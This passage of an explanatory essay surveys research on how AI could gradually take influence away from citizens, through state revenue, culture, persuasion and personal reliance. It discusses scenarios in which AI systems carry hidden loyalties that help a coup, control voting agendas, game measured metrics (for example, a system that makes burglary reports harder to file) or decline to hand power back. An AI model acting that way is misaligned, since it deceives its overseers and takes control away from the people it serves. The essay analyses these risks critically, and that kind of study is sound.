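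Redistribution would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens depend on the government for money, when the government now depends on them. Citizens living on state payments could no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to withhold taxes, and the government could put pressure on them by threatening to stop the payments.

Police and soldiers restrain a government in two ways. It has to avoid badly antagonising them or the communities they come from, and they can refuse its orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march past, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in spring 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the government found other commanders to lead them.

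Autonomous weapons have no ties to the people they might be used against, and engineers could build them to obey any order from the right person. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help states predict unrest and stop it before it grows. People would then lose revolution as a last resort, even if their rulers never gave a brutal order. But engineers could equally build machines that refuse unlawful orders, and such machines might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts do. How well this protected citizens would depend largely on who decided which orders the machines treated as lawful.

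Law also depends on people at present, because they write it, interpret it and decide how strictly to enforce it. AI systems that took over this work might produce rules suited to other machines, with thousands of interlocking conditions that change every night. If a shopkeeper lost her licence under such rules, she would need an AI system to explain why, and a judge reviewing the decision would also need one.

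Most people already find much of the law too complicated, which is why they hire lawyers. A cheap AI lawyer could help a shopkeeper defend herself better than she can today, but it would not help her change the law unless legislators still understood what they were voting on. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a modest example of why that understanding matters. From 2016, the government used an automated calculation to demand welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Legal challenges eventually forced it to concede that the scheme was unlawful and to refund the money. Any campaigner could explain the error, because the calculation spread a year's earnings evenly over every fortnight. A fault in rules that only machines could follow would be much harder to campaign against.

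### What oil states can show

Some governments already depend little on taxes from their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics.

The term "intelligence curse" applies this idea to AI. It comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to have poorer citizens or worse governments than one would expect. On this view, AI is more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states control it, and it brings in revenue without many workers. Governments and companies that got their revenue from AI would lose their incentive to invest in people. The effect could be stronger than with oil, since oil states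 still need people to run ministries and armies and have to plan for the day the oil runs out. People who hold this view want to spread AI tools that keep ordinary people economically useful and to strengthen democratic institutions. They would also rather guard against AI-related disasters with defensive technology than put a few people in charge of all AI.

Unlike an oilfield, though, computing can move to a country with lower taxes, so governments may find AI revenue harder to capture.

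Oil revenue also leaves rulers a wide choice in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both ruled by long-serving autocrats and had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's sultan may have done more for his people because he came to power during an armed rebellion and had to win them over. If fear of revolt explains his generosity, an AI-run security service could remove a ruler's need to be generous.

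Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that oil-rich countries differ from others in many other ways, so a desert monarchy, for example, might have remained a monarchy without oil. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

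Andersen and Ross (2014) reran this analysis in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that each side was partly right. Most of the 200 years provide little evidence about the effects of oil, because no country produced even $100 worth per head before 1918 and only four did by 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better contracts, and began to receive the money themselves.

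Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per head count as producers, the difference was fivefold. Most of the 53 resource-reliant countries that Haber and Menaldo studied became more democratic over time, which they took as evidence against a resource curse. Andersen and Ross also dispute this inference, because countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

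The timing is the most useful part of this work for the comparison with AI, because it suggests that oil did political harm only once governments could finance themselves with it, as the argument about taxation would predict. Countries also seem to become more democratic when their oil production declines. Of 36 producers whose output fell for at least ten years, 33 were more democratic a decade after their peak, and on average they outpaced the general trend toward democracy.

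Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of existing studies and found a nontrivial negative link that varies considerably between regions and institutions. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz) describes the possibility that oil stabilises whatever regime is already in place. Oil would then appear to harm democracy mainly because so many developing countries were autocracies when the money arrived. If so, AI revenue is more likely to entrench existing dictators than to bring down established democracies.

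Norway fits that reading. It had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption before it struck oil in 1969, and it still does. It saves its petroleum income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. But oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still do the country's work and serve in its army. Norway's success is good evidence that strong institutions can handle a windfall, but the Norwegian state has never had to decide how to treat citizens it didn't need.

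### Rule by a few people or by nobody

People who worry about a state that doesn't depend on its citizens often fail to distinguish two outcomes. A small group might hold all the power, or institutions run largely by AI might continue in a direction that nobody chose and nobody can change. Suppose a president orders half the country's data centres to close. If she is a dictator with machines that obey her, the data centres close. If nobody is really in charge, the order threatens the government's revenue and defences, so every adviser warns against it, and she withdraws it or loses office to someone who will.

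In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the concentration of power as a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI could create a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom.

A coup could concentrate power much faster than markets would. Plotters have always needed many accomplices, and Kapp failed because he had too few. AI could replace the accomplices. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with systems that obey him personally, then order them to ignore an election result. Someone at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into its systems, which would behave normally until governments depended on them. A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

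Most proposed safeguards try to restore the check that existed when seizing power required the help of many people, who could refuse. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and outside experts could test the systems for hidden loyalties. Companies could guard against tampering and keep records of how their own staff use powerful models. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a single corrupted system would not control the whole army. They could also give courts and legislatures AI as capable as the executive's.

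These measures would make a coup much harder, but many of them work only if the people they are meant to restrain cooperate. A machine that obeys the law also offers little protection against a leader who can change the law first, as Hitler did with the Enabling Act of 1933.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about the outcome in which nobody is in charge. Tests for hidden loyalties would not detect it, because every system would be doing its job.

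Measures that make a coup less likely can make people more likely to lose control to AI gradually, and vice versa. Spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries makes a coup harder, but it also creates more competitors, each under pressure to hand decisions to AI in order to keep up. Putting AI under a single authority relieves that pressure but means a plotter has to capture only one target. A coup may also lead to a gradual loss of control, since a dictator who relied on AI for policing, administration and advice might eventually have little more real choice than his subjects.

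### Whether institutions can outlive the need for citizens

Constitutions, elections and political habits can survive the conditions that produced them. For example, the United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and Germany in 2011, but neither country took the vote away from the young people it no longer needed as soldiers.

A state's need for labour doesn't easily explain welfare spending. Retired people do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Governments also support severely disabled people who will never work. They do this partly because pensioners vote and partly because most voters think it right to help. But the support also depends on working people, who pay for it, have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A state in which nobody's work mattered would have no such group to rely on.

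Legal rights have sometimes failed to protect even people whose labour was in demand. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden racial restrictions on voting since 1870. But once the federal government had stopped enforcing it, the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

Institutions can also keep their form after losing their power. Roman senators went on meeting for centuries under the emperors. Every act of the British Parliament still requires the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Elections could similarly continue with honest counts and high turnout while the results made little difference to what the government did.

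Kuwaitis lost influence over their government but kept their state jobs and subsidies. They pay no income tax, and many work for the state. They had an elected parliament, with interruptions, from 1963 until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Inertia therefore seems more likely to preserve people's income than their influence, and it has worked best where governments stopped needing people in one way but still needed them in others. But if democratic habits lasted even a generation after AI began to replace soldiers and officials, voters could still have time to decide which posts must be held by humans, while enough human soldiers and officials remained to enforce the decision.

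## How AI could come to shape culture and personal judgement

Even if voters had a generation to protect positions held by humans, they would do so only if they wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could change what people want by taking over much of culture, meaning the beliefs, customs, stories and art that people pick up from one another.

### Ideas that no longer need people

The argument draws on the study of cultural evolution, which compares the spread of ideas to the spread of genes. People alter ideas as they pass them on, and the ideas they copy most become common. An idea may spread because it is true or useful, or because it is catchy or frightening. Until now, ideas have depended on people to remember and repeat them, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members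 in the United States in the mid-19th century and have only a handful today.

Because ideas need human hosts, the most harmful ones don't last, but they can still spread first. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting crops because a prophecy promised that the dead would return with better herds. Tens of thousands starved before the belief faded.

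AI could remove even this limit, because software can now write a story, recommend it, summarise it and reply to it. A useful comparison is rabies, which kills almost everyone who develops symptoms and rarely passes between people. It would die out if people were its only hosts, but it persists because dogs and bats carry it.

Suppose 1,000 people hold a harmful belief, and each wins over an average of 0.8 others before giving it up. The next round has 800 believers, the one after that has 640, and the belief dies out after about 5,000 people have held it. If AI accounts convert another 1,000 people in every round, the number of believers per round rises to about 5,000 and stays there for as long as the accounts keep running, however much the belief harms the people who hold it.

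AI would also change which ideas succeed. Job applicants already write their CVs with screening software in mind. A songwriter has to please listeners, but if AI systems choose the music, a song that suits those systems will do better. This does little harm if the systems pick what listeners would have picked, but they may instead pick whatever keeps people listening.

Ideas could also change much faster. An AI system could write a thousand versions of a political message overnight, test them on different audiences and build on the most effective ones. Good ideas would improve faster too, but people need time to see how a belief affects the people who adopt it.

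People also lack learned defences against new kinds of influence. Most people delete an email from a stranger who offers them a fortune, because they have heard of others losing money that way. They had years to learn this while the trick stayed much the same. They have far less experience of a patient AI adviser that remembers their troubles, is available all night and belongs to a company. AI could help people spot manipulation, but they would then rely on AI for that too.

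The comparison with evolution is weakened by the fact that people design AI systems and can change them. Companies also train these systems on human writing and try to please human customers, so human taste still has a strong effect on what AI produces. The argument becomes more convincing as more of culture passes from one AI system to another without a person choosing it.

### Three ways to lose control of a decision

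People can also lose control of decisions while their beliefs and tastes stay the same. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe how this could happen. Their model, published by the policy research organisation RAND, is about decisive coalitions, which are groups that get their way whenever their members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. In a council of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

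In this model, people can lose control in three ways. One is human disenfranchisement, in which automation removes people from the decision. For example, the council might let software decide planning applications.

Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the group that decides. Suppose the council adds four AI members that run the same model and always vote alike. A majority is now five out of nine, so the AI members win whenever even one of the five councillors sides with them.

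The third is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but shapes the options people see. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options AI had excluded. An invented example shows how powerful it can be. Three councillors must choose one project for an empty site, and they rank the projects as follows.

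| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Park | Library | Clinic |
| B | Library | Clinic | Park |
| C | Clinic | Park | Library |

In a hypothetical vote, three people are choosing between a library, a clinic and a park, and an AI system cuts the list to two before they vote. If it leaves out the library, the clinic beats the park by two votes to one. If it leaves out the park, the library beats the clinic, and if it leaves out the clinic, the park beats the library. The AI system can therefore determine which project wins, even though people cast every vote and a majority supports the winner.

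An AI that draws up a council's shortlist of projects has less power if one project would beat each of the others. The AI can block that project by leaving it out, but can't make a third-placed project win. Councillors could also insist on adding their own options. Human officials who draw up shortlists have the same power, and a council can question them about what they left out.

Counting votes would not reveal the problem, because any two councillors can still decide between the projects on the list. But a project that the AI system can leave off the list wins only if the system includes it and two councillors vote for it.

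Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A country run by three generals would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the coalition. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not recover from an end state in which AI is in control: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

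He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system handles. A drop in overrides is hard to interpret, because the system may have improved or people may have stopped checking it. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend considering a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. Their model can help measure a loss of human control, but it isn't evidence that one is under way.

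### How well AI persuades people

AI could also change voters' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. In three of them, paid online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

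AI changed people's views more than any group of human persuaders. It shifted them 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

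Most of this advantage seems to come from how much information AI provides. AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

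In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations was also undetectable. A single conversation with AI therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's independence. The experiments don't show whether talking to the same system every day would sustain or increase the effect. Participants were also paid to give a stranger their attention, which few voters would do for long unpaid, and the experiments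 did not test persuasion by trusted friends or in person.

### What people hand over in private

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that help from an AI system could lead people away from their own judgement even when nobody has told the system to change their views. When the paper came out, two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for the risk that users would form false beliefs, adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it take actions that should express their values.

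Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were plotting against them. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

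These ratings mostly measure risk. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so, or lower, because the AI raters made mistakes. Over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Four false alarms in every 10,000 conversations would account for about half of the most common severe cases.

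In a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It is unclear how much of the increase reflects changes in Claude, in its users or in who chooses to leave ratings.

The same sample offers some support for the argument about cultural selection. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Companies train AI partly on human approval, so answers that weaken people's judgement could become more common because people enjoy them. But conversations with signs that users regretted their actions received fewer thumbs-ups than usual. When tested, a model of the kind companies use to score answers during training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged the risky answers.

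Some users treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner, sometimes with a name and an anniversary. Conversations with stronger attachment showed more risk and more signs of actual harm, though distress could make people both more attached and more likely to follow bad advice. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained contact with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Participants in one trial readily followed the AI's personal advice. A companion could provide the repeated, trusted contact that the persuasion experiments lacked, but the Claude data don't show whether companions change anyone's politics.

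### Whether people lose the skill to disagree

People can more easily question advice on a task they could do themselves. The best evidence on whether they lose the ability to do a task after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

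The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but the study could not rule out other explanations, such as a change in season or in the mix of patients. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that beginners who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors.

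AI may also help doctors while they are using it. In a Danish trial reported in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of 400 patients with AI and in 46.6% of 395 without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies of everyday practice have been less encouraging. If the Danish and Polish results hold up, patients would be better off as long as the software worked, but fewer doctors would be able to tell when it had stopped.

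### From private reliance to lost influence

None of this shows that people are losing influence over society. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the personal disempowerment they studied. For example, a prisoner may see the world clearly and act on her own values without having any power, while a deluded dictator may still have a lot of power.

People's private reliance on AI could weaken their collective influence if it led many of them to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 voters must judge whether a dam is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. If all the voters instead follow one AI system that is right 80% of the time, each voter's judgement improves, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Whoever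 controls the system could also decide the vote.

Real voters read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so their mistakes have never cancelled out this neatly. They could also consult different AI systems. But there is some evidence that AI makes people more alike. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with AI made people's work more similar, and one in which an opinionated assistant shifted the opinions its users expressed.

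Governments could also find it harder to learn what people want. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a forest but is short of time, so she asks AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates her view. One such comment hardly matters, but if 10,000 residents did the same, officials could misread the whole town. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI could make institutions less responsive to the public in this way, and lists homogenised beliefs and an "epistemic flood" among the threats.

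The effect of AI persuasion on collective influence is less certain, because rival campaigns could use equally good AI and largely cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying both sides could still favour one by deciding which positions its models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich lobby.

The studies give reasonable evidence that AI can sway individuals and that some people defer to it too much. The collective effect is still a prediction, and it would depend heavily on how many people use the same few systems. It could also weaken people's influence over the economy and the state by making them less likely to object to changes in either.

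### Experts, books and machines

People have always relied on others for most of what they know. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Writing may have done that, but few people would give up books to get their memory back. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that a traveller who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but still chooses where to go. They also argue that deferring to someone is disempowering when it leads people to believe false things or act against their own values, but not in itself.

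AI can also improve people's judgement and widen what they can do. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to manage. To protect his judgement, he writes down his own ideas before consulting a model. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed if its claims are accurate, though accuracy varied widely between models. They cite earlier experiments showing that AI can talk people either out of conspiracy theories or into them.

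Relying on AI is most like relying on experts when people can check the advice and go elsewhere. A patient who doubts her doctor can see another, who may have trained at a different hospital and has a professional duty to put her interests first. If she consults an AI system, the same system may also advise her on her marriage and her vote, and a rival system may have been trained on much of the same text. Companies and governments can change much of this by testing systems independently, making it easy to switch between them and supporting developers with different interests. These measures would help most while enough people can still do the work themselves and recognise bad advice.

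## Whether societies would notice and stop the loss of influence

People who lose influence in one part of life often defend themselves through another. Workers whose employer ignores them may vote for a party that will regulate the employer, and voters who distrust the government may turn to newspapers, churches or the courts. Losing influence over the economy might therefore do little lasting harm if people noticed it and could still use the state and culture to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the connections that let one area correct another can also spread the damage.

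### How a loss in one area spreads

Money buys influence over laws and beliefs, whether its owner is a trade union campaigning for safer factories or an employer opposing that campaign. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades lobbying governments and shaping public attitudes to smoking. If AI-run businesses held most of the money, they could do the same on a larger scale, and favourable laws would then bring them more money.

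Societies could lose influence without anyone planning it. AI companies already oppose some regulation to protect their profits, and governments compete to develop AI because it promises wealth and military strength. Some people who have close relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma around such relationships. These groups all act for ordinary reasons, but each makes it slightly harder to limit AI's role.

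The tobacco case also shows that people can reverse this kind of damage. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11% did by 2023. Researchers published the evidence, state governments sued the companies, and voters accepted higher taxes and smoking bans. But the decline took decades, and people could still sue, vote and stop buying cigarettes. The government also did not rely on tobacco companies for most of its revenue.

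Because the economy, the state and culture affect one another, keeping influence over one can also help people keep influence over the others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people remain far richer than AI systems, they will probably keep their influence over culture too. AI may produce most films and songs, but it will have to produce what people pay for. The post still predicts a significant concentration of economic power, though among people rather than AI systems. On this view, households that stayed rich could preserve people's influence over the state and culture, so the economy would be the most important area to defend.

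### How a remedy can shift the burden

The obvious way to keep households rich is for the state to tax AI businesses and share out the money. Suppose a country has ten million adults who each earn $50,000 a year and pay $15,000 in tax, which provides all of the government's $150 billion in revenue. AI then takes over most of the work, and the average wage falls to $10,000, on which people pay $3,000 in tax. The government collects $400 billion from AI businesses and pays every adult $30,000 a year.

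The policy works, and people now have $37,000 to live on after tax, compared with $35,000 before. But if a tenth of them refused to pay tax, the government would lose only 0.7% of its revenue, compared with 10% in the old economy. It would lose over 9% if businesses that paid a tenth of the AI taxes left the country, so it has more reason to listen to those businesses than to the people. The government could also take away about four-fifths of anyone's income by stopping a payment.

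Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who used to rely on their wages now rely on the state to keep treating them well, just as the state's reasons for doing so are weakening.

Voters could respond by demanding more direct control over the government, for example through frequent referendums. Policy would then depend more on what voters believe, and therefore on whoever influences their beliefs. The state could regulate AI-made news and entertainment to protect voters from manipulation, but this would give officials power over what voters learn about the government. Each remedy solves one problem but makes people more dependent on another part of society that AI is also changing.

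The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the paper, doubts that taxation matters so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he mentions Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax, all of whom could still vote. He thinks rulers hold back mainly because people might strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. If he is right, the tax figures in the example matter less, but the fall in wages still matters as much, because it shows few employers still need the workers.

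Shifting a burden to the state can still be worthwhile. A pensioner who depends on the state is usually safer than one who depends on a single employer, and a country with honest courts and a free press might be a reliable source of income for a long time. The argument is a reason to protect the state from capture before relying on it more heavily, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail.

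### When the figures look good

Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that people could find it hard to notice that something is wrong, because the usual signs of trouble would be missing. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals such as helping that person decide whether to vote for the candidate. AI would make people much better at achieving easily measured goals, so society would increasingly get what it can measure.

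Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the official figure is 600. One AI system sends patrols to the right streets and prevents 200 burglaries, lowering the figure to 480. Another makes the reporting form longer, so that only 40% of victims complete it. The figure falls to 400, though there are as many burglaries as before. A mayor who compares the two systems by the official figure will choose the second.

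Something similar has happened without AI. In 2014, inspectors found that police in England and Wales were failing to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them. The inspectors discovered this by checking a sample of victims' reports against the official records, which they could do because they had access to both and understood them.

Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. As the systems grow more complex, though, people would need AI to check them, and they would judge that AI by measurable results too. Companies might earn high profits by manipulating their customers. Investors might try to use their wealth to change the world, while their advisers only convince them that they are succeeding.

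In this scenario, people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many vaguely sense it, and some join reform movements, but they don't know what to reform. Experts disagree because people are getting richer and the worst abuses resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down on its own soon falls behind economically and militarily.

Christiano says this could happen if researchers fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend. That makes his scenario easier to prevent than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which doesn't depend on such a failure. A system that tried to do what the mayor intended would understand that the mayor wanted fewer burglaries, but it would also supply good figures before an election if that was what the mayor actually wanted.

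### Warnings and sudden collapse

A crisis might alert people to their loss of influence, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path that includes many crises and still ends in catastrophe. The paper contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one extremely capable AI system causes a disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse it cannot recover from.

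Her example takes place in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Convincing fakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, and hackers break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't organise a joint response because they face crises at home and few people trust them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

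In Kasirzadeh's account, people notice almost every harm, since unemployment and hacking are hard to miss. But separate groups of experts deal with privacy, jobs and extreme risks, and nobody adds the harms together. Kasirzadeh calls this the risk fragmentation problem. It is nearly the opposite of Christiano's account, in which people look at the total and find it satisfactory.

Kasirzadeh's scenario, unlike a quiet loss of influence, also needs a reason why society couldn't rebuild. Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic supports her claim about speed, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would fail. Scientists on several continents shared their work and had vaccines ready within a year, and the world economy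 exceeded its pre-pandemic size in 2021.

A smaller disaster could do some good by persuading people to act. But Christiano warns that if companies and governments are good at fixing minor AI failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one, and the first failure large enough to alarm everyone might also be too large to recover from.

### Why people might fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts like these portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out feedback that would slow the process, such as a political backlash. He calls their approach technologically deterministic, meaning that it assumes technology advances largely by its own logic and society adapts to it.

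Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, when a company dismisses workers, the political effect depends less on whether AI replaced them than on whether the public blames AI. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, which could come before the technology does. If many people believed they were about to lose control, they might therefore act to prevent it.

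Workers have often resisted new machines, with mixed results. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the movement faded. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines across southern England. Courts transported hundreds of the labourers to Australia, but many farmers were slow to replace the machines.

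American screenwriters did better in 2023, when a 148-day strike ended with film and television studios agreeing not to make writers use AI. The studios also agreed not to treat AI-written text as source material, which would have let them pay writers less. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. However, the screenwriters won these terms when the studios still needed them.

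People who benefit from AI would also oppose efforts to resist it. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI's expansion, in conflict with radicals who have lost work or independence because of it. Countries would probably also follow different paths. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, and the Communist Party can control how companies in China use AI. He therefore doubts the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be global.

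Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries compete, so those that keep people in charge may lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička also overstates his complaint. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm allows for local recoveries, and she mentions a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolt, though they expect AI surveillance to weaken both. They all recognise that people could push back, but they say little about how hard or how early people might do so, and Jedlička is right that this could change the outcome.

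A calculation with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence. Without resistance, each point they lost would lead to the loss of another 1.2 points in the next round, because whoever gained it would use it to gain more. Resistance reduces the 1.2 in proportion to the influence people still have, by 0.6 when they have all of it and by 0.3 when they have half. After an initial loss of 10 points, they lose another 6.6, then 4.6, then 3.4, and they end up with about 64. After an initial loss of 20, the losses shrink for a few rounds but then grow again, and by the ninth round people have no influence left.

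| Initial loss | Influence after 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 79 | 71 | about 64 |
| 20 points | 54 | 25 | 0 |

Resistance is equally strong in both rows, but it depends on the influence it is meant to protect, so it works early on but fails once people have lost too much of that influence. If people could resist just as strongly with no influence left, both losses would eventually level off. The dispute is therefore partly about whether resistance has any source of strength that AI would not weaken. Shared anger might be one, since being powerless can make people angrier, but it may achieve little without strikes, votes or sympathetic soldiers.

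Societies might also have little time to respond. Mowshowitz mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that the process could take five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. A response as slow as the campaign against smoking would have barely started in that time.

Jedlička cites union bargaining, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training data as early signs of resistance, but accepts that they are too small to halt AI's spread. He also concedes that governments might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that people could gradually lose influence for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique gives good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but much less reason to expect that resistance would succeed.

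### Whether AI advisers would raise the alarm

Some optimists think people would have better help than the Luddites did. If everyone had an AI adviser that was honest, loyal to them and as capable as any company's, it could explain that clause 412 of a new law would weaken their right to appeal, estimate how much that might harm them and find a million others who object. If a company's AI systems began to work against the public, people's advisers would detect this and voters or courts could stop the company, so people would lose influence only if they knowingly chose to.

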